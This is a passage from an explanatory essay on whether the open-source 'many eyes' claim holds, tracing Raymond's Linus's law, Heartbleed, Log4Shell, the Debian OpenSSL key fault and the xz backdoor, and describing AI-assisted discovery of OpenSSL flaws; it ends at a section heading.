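# Many-Eyes Review in Open Source, and What Changes When One Person Works with AI Agents

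## What is the many-eyes claim, and who reviews open source code?

Open source software is published with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. The Linux operating system is the best-known example. Much other software relies on open source code. The company behind npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript code, estimated that 97 percent of the code in a modern web application came from npm, as Nadia Eghbal reported in Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (2019).

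The many-eyes claim is that flaws in open source code are found quickly because many people can look at it. The programmer Eric Raymond named it Linus's law in a 1997 essay, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Supporters have since used the claim as a reason to trust open source software with security, which goes further than Raymond did. Whether anyone has looked at a given line of code depends heavily on how it reaches the people who run it.

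### From author to user

A project keeps its source code in a repository, an online store that records each revision as a commit. Suppose someone fixes a leap-year bug in a small library for reading dates. Anyone who proposes a change like this is called a contributor. The contributor copies the repository, commits the fix to the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project's own code. According to *About pull requests*, a guide from the hosting service GitHub, other people then usually read the altered lines and comment on them, automated tests run, the contributor revises, and somebody merges the result.

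A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes into an open source project and publish its releases. Code review is the inspection of a change by someone other than its author. It is especially important in open source because maintainers do not employ their contributors and cannot give them orders. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) treats review as the only way maintainers can exercise power over contributors. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for researchers, around 70 percent said that one to three people typically review a change. Research software is only one part of the field, but the figure suggests that few people review each change.

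Once the leap-year fix is merged, the maintainer prepares a release, usually by labelling one commit with a version number and producing a release archive, the file that others install or build. The archive may differ from the repository. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for a mismatch: automated build steps rewrite version numbers, the archive includes compiled files that were never in the source, or the source has changed since the build. *No Snake Oil* (2026) points out that a Python package's version label does not necessarily mark the commit from which the maintainer built the release.

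The maintainer then uploads the release to a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI (for Python) that keeps its own copy of the code for developers to download. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how much those copies differed from the public source and how much of the code a second person had checked. They took the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and tried to trace every changed line back to a reviewed commit. In 20.1 percent of the updates, at least one file was not in the repository, sometimes for a good reason (a program had generated it) and sometimes because somebody had included it by accident. Counting only the lines they could trace, 52.5 percent of updates had only partial review, and 9.0 percent of packages had full review for every sampled update. Their tool looked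 for evidence of review on GitHub, so it would have missed discussion by email. Still, these were the most popular packages, which one would expect to get the most attention.

Most people who run the date library did not choose it. It reaches them as a dependency, which is outside software that a program needs to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a project may have hundreds, and developers often take in updates automatically. The leap-year fix spreads easily this way, but so does a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it) or a backdoor (a hidden way in that someone added on purpose). An attack that reaches its victims through software they trust and install is called a supply-chain attack.

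The npm package event-stream shows how such an attack can bypass readers. Its author, Dominic Tarr, gave control of the package to a stranger who had emailed offering to maintain it. The package later included code that stole users' bitcoin. According to SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, the attacker published a malicious version without a corresponding update to the source code, so even a diligent reader of the public source would have seen nothing wrong. Provenance, a verifiable record of which source code and build process produced a release, addresses this gap. According to *SoK* (2025), npm began accepting signed provenance statements only in early 2023, and PyPI in late 2024.

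### What Raymond wrote

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) contrasts two ways of building software. In the "cathedral", a small group works in private and releases rarely. In the "bazaar", which is how Linux grew, developers release constantly and take corrections from anyone. Raymond first presented the essay at the Linux Kongress on 21 May 1997, and O'Reilly published it as a book in 1999.

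The law is the eighth of the essay's numbered lessons and appears in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. Raymond wrote, "Given a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base ..." The better-known short version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

The formal wording of the many-eyes claim describes testing and repair rather than the reading that "eyeballs" suggests. Beta-testers, who run early versions of a program, hit a problem and characterise it by pinning down the conditions under which it occurs. A co-developer then sees how to fix it. The wording does not describe strangers auditing the code for security holes. When Raymond showed him the idea, Torvalds said that one person finds the problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

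Raymond's evidence was mostly Linux itself. He argued that if the law were false, a system so complex, with thousands of people changing it, should at some point have collapsed under undiscovered deep bugs. Instead, it ran for months or years without stopping. This is decent evidence about bugs that crash a computer, but much weaker evidence about security, because a program with a serious vulnerability can work perfectly for every honest user.

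People other than Raymond extended the many-eyes claim from debugging to security. A 2006 post on a Microsoft blog quoted a white paper, commissioned by the Linux company Red Hat, that presented "many eyeballs" as the source of open source software's security advantage. The Microsoft writer, whose company competed with Red Hat, replied that being able to inspect code does not show that anyone does, and correctly noted that Raymond's formal rule never mentions visual inspection.

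### Four claims under one name

Today, the many-eyes claim may mean that a second person checks each change before the project accepts it, that outsiders read the published code, that users who notice odd behaviour can trace its cause, or that the chance of exposure deters attackers. Any one of these can be true of a project when the others are false. Each depends on someone who looks at the code, has the skill to recognise the flaw, judges independently, and sees the same code that users install.

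Checking before acceptance can work very well. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) contains a first-hand account of a programmer who posted a change for review and received a list of bugs before deciding how to test it. The programmer fixed those, posted again, and received more. According to the same account, the success of review depends on how many people look at the code and how many of them have the experience to find its bugs. In this case the reviewers happened to know distributed filesystems. Review by a second person also protects against malicious authors. Imtiaz and Williams argue that if every line traces back to two people, one stolen account or rogue maintainer is not enough to get bad code through. That protection disappears if the second person trusts the first without checking the code.

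Many-eyes review also requires a second person, which Raymond's bazaar model doesn't guarantee. In a section added in September 2000, Raymond described a typical project as a core of one to three developers, often just one, surrounded by a "halo" of testers and occasional contributors that could number in the hundreds. People in the halo send reports and proposals to the core, but nothing obliges them to check the core's work. Many widely used projects have a single maintainer. Someone who works alone with coding agents, AI systems that write, test and submit code over many steps with little human direction, may have a pull request and a page of review comments for every change but still have no second person to review it.

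A larger group of outsiders could also read the code. Seth Kenlon, in *Understanding Linus's Law for open source security* (2021), lists new developers who must learn the code before they can add to it, packagers who prepare programs for Linux distributions, system administrators, people who sort bug reports, and security researchers. Most of them read the code for some purpose other than a security audit, and this affects what they read. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), a study of errors in the Linux kernel, observes that code people often run or compile is more likely to be reviewed.

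John Viega's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, published in Datamation, describes Mailman, a mailing-list program whose early code Viega wrote before learning much about security. For three years, until March 2000, the program contained security holes that anyone with a text-search tool and a little security knowledge could have found in seconds. People installed it thousands of times, but nobody reported the holes. Viega's explanation was that every user assumed somebody else had audited the code. Having many users adds no scrutiny when each one relies on the others to review the code.

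Skilled reviewers are also scarce, and they cost money. A programmer who reviewed OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for the US defence research agency DARPA admitted in O'Reilly's *Open Source and Security* to having put the job off until the agency paid for it. The programmer had delayed partly because the job was big and partly because they were certain they would find problems, which they did. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in OpenSSL in 2014, had gone unnoticed for two years. Even experts who look may miss flaws. Viega's other case was wu-ftpd, a file-transfer server of under 8,000 lines, in which several flaws survived for years while both hackers and professional auditors examined the code. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, wrote in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) that what matters is "that people really look", with analysis tools as well as their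 eyes, and that the people who design, write and review secure code know how to build secure systems. Bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws, are one way to recruit such people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a paper on these programs, states that Raymond's law "tends to hold", though its statistical model also implies that searchers with enough resources will always find more vulnerabilities.

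Tracing odd behaviour is closest to what Raymond had in mind. A user without the source can report only a symptom, but a user with it can report that a particular variable overflows under particular conditions, and a developer can often fix the fault after a quick look. Raymond also argued that it helps to have many people searching. A subtle bug may produce many symptoms, with many paths back to the cause, some easy to follow and some very hard. One expert who tries the paths in sequence may start with a hard one. If many people on different machines try different paths at once, somebody will probably find an easy one, even if none of them is as good as the expert. Making their searches independent takes almost no extra effort, because their computers and habits differ.

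Proprietary software can have large numbers of users too. Microsoft had more than a million people testing one Windows XP update before its release. With open source, a user who notices a problem can also find its cause in the code, as an engineer did in 2024 by tracing slow logins to the xz backdoor. Ordinary users can't do this for a flaw that causes no symptoms until an attacker uses it.

Deterrence requires the least actual reading, because it works through what people expect. *Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) argued that openness makes developers more careful, because everyone can see sloppy code and its writers lose respect. Attackers might similarly be deterred by having to put malicious code in public. The paper also reported that Linux developers discovered a backdoor inside a harmless-looking error check in November 2003, so the risk of exposure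 was real, but it had not prevented the attempt.

Viega doubted that such discoveries prove much. Malicious code added to a security tool called TCP wrappers was found quickly in 1999, but it was obviously out of place, whereas a well-made backdoor looks like an ordinary bug. An attacker can lose very little when such a backdoor is found, because it passes for a mistake. The risk to reputation also does little to deter someone who has none, like the person who took over event-stream, who was known only by a username. It is nearly impossible to measure how many attackers openness has deterred, because those who gave up left no record.

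### Glass's objection

Robert Glass, a writer on software engineering, listed "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" as a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. Coding Horror's *Revisiting The Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* reprints the list, where it is the eighth fallacy. According to Petersen in *Book Reviews Section*, Glass objected only that nobody had shown the claim to be true, and did not suggest that open source was better or worse than the alternative. The objection was fair, because Raymond had argued from Linux and from fetchmail, a mail program that Raymond ran as a deliberate test, without comparing them to a similar closed project.

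The usual reply is that openness allows scrutiny but does not guarantee it. Hoepman and Jacobs, who give the fullest version, grant that publishing source code does not ensure that any qualified person will read it, and that attackers "most surely" will. They also grant that opening a program makes its existing flaws easier to find, so a successful attack becomes more likely at first. But publication adds no new flaws, and it lets any user examine the program, hire someone else to do so, or repair it without waiting for the vendor, while users of closed software have to trust the vendor.

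I think this reply succeeds, at the price of giving up the prediction.

Raymond expected problems to surface quickly, while Hoepman and Jacobs mostly defend the right to look for them. They also cite evidence that fixes for open source software appear almost twice as fast as fixes for closed software, but that figure covers only the time after somebody knows about a flaw. They give no numbers for finding flaws, which Torvalds considers the harder part.

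## Why did Heartbleed go unnoticed for two years?

Heartbleed is the best-known example of a serious flaw that went unreported for years in public code. The flaw was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that web servers such as Apache and Nginx use for HTTPS, the secure form of web traffic. Many mail servers, private networks and printers also rely on it. OpenSSL's code had been public since the project began in 1998, 16 years before the flaw came to light.

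### The missing check

OpenSSL implements a protocol called TLS, which has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL used the stated length without comparing it to the data that had actually arrived. If someone sent one byte and gave the length as 64,000, the reply contained that byte and almost 64,000 more from neighbouring memory, which could include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity. The fix was a short check that discards a heartbeat message if the stated length exceeds the contents.

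Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the heartbeat feature. Stephen Henson, the only OpenSSL developer without another full-time job, reviewed it and added it to the source code on 31 December 2011. Seggelmann had contributed to OpenSSL before and had co-written the heartbeat standard, which already required programs to discard messages whose stated length was too large. He later told the Sydney Morning Herald that he had missed the length check and that the reviewer had apparently missed it too. The heartbeat first shipped in OpenSSL 1.0.1, on 14 March 2012.

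After the flaw had gone unnoticed for two years, two teams found it within a fortnight of each other. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reconstructs the dates. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. When the OpenSSL team learned of the second discovery, it decided to publish a fix. On 7 April it released version 1.0.1g and an advisory that thanked Mehta for the discovery (OpenSSL, 2014).

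Mehta has said he found the flaw while auditing OpenSSL's TLS code line by line, and Codenomicon's engineers found it while improving a product that tests other software. Either reading or testing could therefore have exposed it at any time since 2012. The two discoveries may have come close together partly by luck, but researchers had just disclosed serious flaws in Apple's TLS code and in GnuTLS, another open source library, which gave people a reason to examine OpenSSL closely.

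Popular accounts give very different figures for how many sites Heartbleed exposed. Durumeric and colleagues could not measure this directly, because many popular sites installed the fix within hours. They estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were exposed. The lower figure counts sites that ran affected server software and supported newer versions of TLS, which had arrived in the same OpenSSL release as the heartbeat. The upper figure counts sites that ran such software and supported the heartbeat. The web survey company Netcraft found the heartbeat enabled on 17.5 percent of the secure sites in its own sample, which is probably the source of the 18 percent in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. Codenomicon's figure of 66 percent was actually the combined market share of Apache and Nginx.

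Durumeric and colleagues also searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks from before the disclosure. Attempts began less than a day after it and came from almost 700 sources. A leaking server normally kept working, so users saw nothing wrong to investigate.

### Who was looking after OpenSSL?

Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project through the OpenSSL Software Foundation, described its finances shortly after the disclosure in an essay that Zeus News reprinted. The foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, a figure that became famous, but most of the project's income came from contract work. Even so, the foundation had never taken in $1 million in a year. Marquess told LinuxInsider that the developers were "mostly part-time volunteers with full-time day jobs". Henson was the exception, but when Marquess first learned Henson's income, it was less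 than a fifth of Marquess's own salary as a defence consultant.

The contracts did little for security. Customers paid for new features, or for the certification that the US government requires of encryption software. Marquess thought the certification made the code worse. Almost nobody paid for code review or general maintenance. Marquess said in an article that Portside reposted that OpenSSL had never had a security audit.

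More customers would not have solved this, because the foundation had no qualified developer free to do the work. It charged $250 an hour and already had about $100,000 of signed contracts that it could not start. Marquess thought it needed at least six people working full time. In the week after the disclosure, about 200 people donated around $9,000 in total, enough for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate. Three days after the disclosure, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky complained that the world was building its most important technology on "shockingly underfunded infrastructure" (Kaminsky, 2014).

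Larger sums followed in April 2014, when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected software that much of the internet depends on. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and other companies each pledged $300,000 over three years. The fund paid for two developers to work on OpenSSL full time and for an outside audit of the code. In a roadmap published that June, the OpenSSL team listed a lack of code review, inconsistent coding style and the library's complexity among the project's problems. The team began to require a second member to review each change, and in 2015 it reformatted all the source code in a single style.

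### Four explanations

Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, said at a conference that in cases like this "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Kerner, 2015, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*). The foundation had an interest in this explanation because it was raising money to pay people to review code, but the evidence for it is good. Nobody was paid to review the code, and nobody had audited it. Durumeric and colleagues also describe the heartbeat feature as largely unused, and most services didn't need it because the ordinary internet connection already does the same job. Code that few people run gets few readers, as the study of faults in the Linux kernel also suggested.

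Marquess disagreed, at least with the literal version. The OpenSSL team had reviewed the change. Large companies and government agencies used OpenSSL, and many security researchers had studied it and published papers on its flaws. Any of those researchers would have been proud to find this one. Marquess concluded that the mystery was why such things did not happen more often. This is a fair reply to the claim that no expert ever read the source code, but a researcher can spend years on OpenSSL's cryptography without reading an optional feature added in 2012.

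Others blamed the state of OpenSSL's code, which better explains why people avoided reading it than why a reader would have missed Heartbleed. The code was long, old and full of provisions for operating systems that hardly anyone still used. Developers from the OpenBSD project disliked it so much that they started their own version, LibreSSL, in the same month as the disclosure and deleted tens of thousands of lines within weeks. The bug itself was an omission, which is harder to spot than a wrong line, but Durumeric and colleagues call it simple, and the code that read the stated length was only a few lines from the code that copied the data.

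Programmers already had tools that look for this kind of mistake. The source-code analysers of the time did not treat the stated length as something an attacker controlled. Fuzzers, which feed a running program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes, would usually have missed the bug on their own because the faulty reply did not crash the server. But Kaminsky wrote that everyone in the field had "some toy that would have fixed this", and a later experiment supports him. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck ran a fuzzer on the old code together with a memory checker that had been available since 2012, and found Heartbleed in about six hours. That combination would have caught the bug if someone had tried it, which leads back to Zemlin's explanation.

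The remaining explanation is that one reviewer was too few. OpenSSL's roadmap gives this some support, since the team thought its review practice was inadequate and changed it. A second reviewer might well have compared the code with the standard, found the rule about excessive lengths, and asked where the check was. But the first reviewer could have done this and didn't. Seggelmann knew the heartbeat better than almost anyone, so a reviewer had reason to concentrate on whether the feature worked. A second reviewer with the same background might have done so too. Jeff Atwood, who writes Coding Horror, also pointed to the shortage of programmers with security training.

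Zemlin's explanation has the most support, if it means that nobody had the job of reading accepted code for security. Review before acceptance missed the flaw, but that was only one chance to catch it. Zemlin's explanation also covers the next 27 months, when anybody could have found the flaw.

### Log4Shell and the Debian fault

These explanations fit two other accidental flaws less well. One of them, Log4Shell, was in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs. Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to look something up, and one kind of lookup could fetch code from another computer and run it, so an attacker only had to get the right text into a log. An outside contributor submitted this kind of lookup in July 2013, a maintainer accepted it, and it came out in a test release that September. Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba's cloud security team, reported the flaw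 in November 2021, and it became public in December, more than eight years after that release.

At least two people had looked at the Log4j change. The lookup did what its author intended, and neither difficult code nor a forgotten check explains what happened. A tool that searches for programming mistakes would have found little to report, and a second reviewer who asked only whether the feature worked would have approved it. Security researchers gave a public talk in 2016 about attacks through the same Java lookup system, but nobody reported the problem in Log4j for another five years. Like OpenSSL, the project depended on a few volunteers, which fits Zemlin's view. But a reviewer had to ask how a stranger might abuse a working feature, and more readers help only if some of them ask that.

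The Debian fault is stranger, because a tool helped to cause it. Debian is a Linux distribution, a collection of programs that volunteers package to work together. In 2006 the person who packaged OpenSSL for Debian removed code that fed random data into the encryption key generator, because a memory-checking tool kept producing warnings about it. They had first asked on an OpenSSL mailing list, where a member of the OpenSSL team favoured removing the code if that helped with debugging. Durumeric and colleagues explain that without this code, Debian's OpenSSL could produce only a few hundred thousand different keys, so an attacker could list them all.

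The faulty package entered Debian's development version in September 2006. Luciano Bello, another Debian developer, discovered the problem, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008, about 20 months later. In this case somebody did ask the right people for a second opinion, but the question left out too much, and the bad answer that came back was about debugging, not about a change that Debian would ship to all its users. Anyone who read OpenSSL's own source code afterwards would not have found the problem, because the change existed only in Debian's copy.

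The durations are hard to compare because they depend so much on luck, and three cases can't establish a rule. But in all three, a second person had a chance to object before users got the code. Henson reviewed the heartbeat, a maintainer accepted the Log4j lookup, and the OpenSSL team answered the Debian question. Adding another reviewer of the same kind therefore looks like a weak remedy. Someone whose task was to look for ways to attack the code would have had a better chance of catching the flaws, especially Heartbleed and Log4Shell.

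### OpenSSL since 2014

OpenSSL now has more staff and a stricter review process, but people still find old flaws in it. Since 2025, AI systems have found many of them. The start-up AISLE began running an AI system on OpenSSL in August 2025. One of its founders, Stanislav Fort, reported a flaw on 16 August and wrote the fix, which OpenSSL (2025) published at the end of September. On 27 January 2026 the project announced twelve more flaws. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's staff with all twelve, one of them jointly with an outside researcher. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's claim that its system found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 numbers in the CVE catalogue, the public register of vulnerabilities.

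OpenSSL's list names the people who reported each flaw but does not mention AI. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days (while curl cancelled its bug bounty)*, AISLE says that humans choose the targets and supervise, while its system searches the code, sorts the results, and writes and tests the fixes. It says staff also check the fixes and reports for important projects by hand, though this rarely changes anything.

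Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reported that some of the January flaws dated from 1998. They had gone unnoticed through the attention that followed Heartbleed, the audit, the arrival of full-time developers and more than ten years of required second review. Of the twelve flaws, ten were low severity and only one was high, so most were less serious than Heartbleed. Several were in parts of the library that hardly anyone uses, such as an old programming interface that OpenSSL tells developers to avoid. The heartbeat code was also rarely used. A human auditor with limited time will sensibly skip such code, but an automated system can easily search the whole library.

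Other companies soon reported flaws too. AISLE took credit for five of the seven flaws that OpenSSL announced in April 2026 and noted that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reported one. The two companies had also found one of the flaws separately, with AISLE reporting it on 6 January and Anthropic 63 days later. In June OpenSSL (2026) announced 18 flaws. The researcher Thai Duong had found the only high-severity one "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", and an Anthropic employee received full or shared credit for seven others. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, announced nine more, two of which the security firm Trail of Bits had found in collaboration with OpenAI.

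Independent discoveries of the same flaw, like the two of Heartbleed, have become common. Four people reported one of the June flaws between 12 March and 28 May, and three reported another within two weeks. Some overlap is natural when many people search the same library, and similar AI tools may be leading them to the same places. This helps get flaws fixed, since finding a flaw no longer depends on one unusually patient reader. But an attacker with similar tools could also find the flaw in the weeks between the first report and the fix.

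People working without declared AI help are also still finding flaws, including some that resemble Heartbleed. In July 2026, SC Media's *HollowByte vulnerability allows denial-of-service attacks on OpenSSL* described a flaw found by a security team at Okta, a company that manages logins. OpenSSL was reserving memory according to the length stated in an incoming message, before the data had arrived. This is a milder form of Heartbleed's mistake, because an attacker could exhaust a server's memory but not read it.

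The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) explains that the flaw OpenSSL disclosed on 29 September was in its code for DTLS, a version of TLS that internet calls use. When OpenSSL had to resend one message while another was only partly sent, it could start reading from the wrong place and send out leftover memory. OpenSSL has not said whether an attacker can cause this, and it has reported no attacks. The flaw affected every release back to the 1.0.2 series, which began in January 2015, so it had been there for more than eleven years, over five times as long as Heartbleed. Laurent Gaffie, of the security firm Secorizon, reported it in August. AISLE's system had been searching OpenSSL for a year by then, but neither it nor anyone else had reported the flaw.

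## Did review succeed or fail in the xz backdoor?

One of the xz project's own maintainers planted the backdoor that became public on 29 March 2024, whereas Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the Debian fault were accidents.

xz is a tool and library for compressing files that comes with most Linux systems. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008 and then maintained the project for years in his spare time. A compression library may not sound like much of a target. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, in a way that made it load xz's library as well. A backdoor in xz could therefore let someone with the right key run commands on a server without logging in.

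### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Most of the known dates come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the programmer Russ Cox pieced together from public emails and the project's revision history. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to xz's mailing list. More followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022. In April, someone posting as Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches took too long to get in, although Collin had already accepted four.

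In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately, and said something had to change because he had too little time. Kumar replied in June that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

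The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses behind these complaints had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. Maintainers of popular projects often receive rude emails from strangers, so the pattern was harder to spot at the time than it looks in hindsight. The day after the disclosure, Russ Allbery (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that anyone can fall for social engineering, because nobody can be suspicious enough to catch every sign and still function in society.

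By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes directly into xz. In March 2023 they changed the settings of Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open source projects, so that its bug reports about xz went to them. Jia Tan also took over the releases. They signed the version label for 5.4.2 that month, but Collin made the archives, according to Collin's later review of the project's history on the website of Tukaani, the group that hosts xz. This corrects Cox, who dates the takeover to 5.4.2. Jia Tan then made the archives for five later releases, and Collin has since checked all five and found nothing malicious.

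### The releases of early 2024

On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published xz 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor. Debian added it to its development version two days later, and Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40. On 4 March testers at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, began seeing memory errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and on 9 March released 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor. Later that month an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian did so on 27 March, and the next day Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

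That same day Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, privately warned Debian and a mailing list for Linux distributions. He went public on 29 March with *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), in which he reported that a failed login had slowed from 0.3 seconds to 0.8.

In *A backdoor in xz* (2024), a comment posted that day on the Linux news site LWN, Freund explained that he was running small speed tests and wanted little else running on the machine. Many accounts say, not quite accurately, that a slow login made him curious. He noticed that the login server was using a surprising amount of processor time on attempts that failed at once because the usernames were wrong. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, traced the activity to xz's library but could not match it to any named function. Freund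 then remembered an odd memory warning from automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier. At first he suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but the fault was in the archives that the xz project had published.

Debian reverted to an older version on the day of the private warning. The bad releases had also reached Fedora's test versions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that updates continuously, but not the stable versions of Debian or Red Hat's commercial Linux. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), a set of interviews with five open source specialists, Aeva Black of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the agency had seen no break-ins resulting from the backdoor. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin published clean releases on 29 May, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024).

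### Why ordinary review missed it

Collin reviewed a lot of Jia Tan's work. His notes on Tukaani describe him fixing a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reverting a change he disliked and catching a bug that another change had introduced. He accepted some additions he thought useless because Jia Tan kept insisting. When he went through the changes again after the attack, he found nearly all of them sound. So for two years review improved honest-looking work, as it usually does, and gave Collin good reason to trust Jia Tan.

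That trust mattered because Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval. A strict rule that a second person must approve every change would have made the attack harder, but the only second person available was Collin, who was tired and had come to rely on Jia Tan. A change from 28 February 2024 suggests how his review might have gone. It contained a tiny error that switched off a security feature in xz, and the record lists Collin as the committer. Cox considered two explanations, that Collin had missed the error or that Jia Tan had forged the record. Collin has since written that he found no sign of forged records, so he probably missed the error.

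Reviewers were also looking in the wrong place. One part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, so nobody could have found it by reading the public repository. The rest was in the repository, but in files that people do not normally read as code. Extra files in a release archive are not alarming in themselves, since many packages have them for innocent reasons.

Collin had questioned one of Jia Tan's archives before. While release 5.4.5 was still unofficial, he noticed that its files had the wrong ownership and permission settings. The most likely cause was that Jia Tan had run the wrong packaging command, but Jia Tan would not admit this, even though admitting it would have ended the questions. Collin built his own archive, compared the contents, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. The same comparison on 5.6.0 might well have exposed the backdoor. But a maintainer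 who has checked several archives from a colleague and found nothing wrong has little reason to keep checking.

In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, LWN editor Jonathan Corbet (2024) warned against blaming the backdoor entirely on Collin's exhaustion. He wrote that paid and rested maintainers also welcome help from strangers, and that giving responsibility to people one has never met is among the strengths of open source. An attacker willing to wait has a good chance of being trusted in many projects.

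### The case for strength

Supporters of open source argued almost immediately that the episode was a success. Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, told DFRLab that if xz had been proprietary, Freund could not have investigated it and the backdoor would have spread widely. Two weeks after the disclosure, Tidelift, a company that pays open source maintainers, published an article claiming that "xz shows the open source model working". Tidelift acknowledged that the attacker had gone to extraordinary lengths to hide the code, but argued that far fewer people could have noticed if the same attacker had taken a job at a commercial software company and changed its private code.

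The blog post *Backdoors are an everyone problem* describes how a short-staffed software company might hire Jia Tan as a contractor, perhaps with less identity checking than a permanent employee would face. The company's customers would never see the code. Christopher Robinson, a security director at Intel, gave DFRLab the real example of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. Attackers got malicious code into its updates in the spring of 2020, and nobody outside noticed until that December.

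One closed-source case and one open-source case cannot settle which model is safer. Robinson also conceded that companies can check their employees' backgrounds and monitor their networks, which volunteers would not accept and could not afford. Openness made the backdoor easier to trace, but it also made Jia Tan's position easier to get, probably easier than a job at a company with careful hiring.

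What Freund did next is a stronger argument for openness. Because the xz maintainer seemed to be involved, he reported the problem to Debian instead of the xz project, then to the other distributions, and then to the public. Someone who notices strange behaviour in a closed product usually has to tell the vendor, and the report may reach the attacker. This happened with xz too, when Red Hat's testers saw memory errors and Jia Tan supplied the "fix". Freund could report the problem to people outside the project, and he had enough of the code to show them what was wrong.

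Other people then did much of the work. Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, and that he had not analysed much of the backdoor. Florian Weimer was the first to isolate the malicious code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to check whether a system was likely to be affected. Raymond's essay had described this division of labour.

### The case for luck

In *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), a post published four days after the disclosure, the security writer Bruce Schneier said the backdoor was discovered more or less by accident, weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux. He thought the consequences would otherwise have been much worse than those of the SolarWinds attack.

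Freund himself wrote in an LWN comment that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences." He happened to be running speed tests that made him care about background activity, on a machine running Debian's development version, while strangers or bots were trying to log in to it. He also happened to remember a warning from weeks before. The backdoor was also slow enough to notice, which a more careful attacker might have avoided.

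Red Hat's testers had come close to finding the backdoor more than three weeks earlier, when they saw the memory errors. On 29 February, a developer trimming unnecessary dependencies proposed that systemd, the software through which OpenSSH loaded xz, stop loading it by default. The project merged the change on 5 March. Cox thinks this would have defeated the attack in later versions, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that it made the attacker hurry. If so, a developer who didn't know about the backdoor helped cause the mistakes that exposed it.

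Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council told DFRLab that he was uneasy about how often security depends on one exceptional person. He mentioned the researcher who found the Log4j flaw and a US State Department analyst who caught government-backed hackers in 2023. Relying on such people may hide weaknesses elsewhere. Scott admitted that these cases may seem common because stories about lone heroes get reported.

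Corbet argued that both readings can be valid. He acknowledged "a massive bit of luck" and wrote that maintainers lack the support they need. But in his view, Freund could act on the luck because open source developers have good tools for examining a running system and do not have to accept strange behavior without an explanation. On an Oxide (2024) podcast, the hosts similarly credited Freund's habit of digging into details.

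### What each reading is about

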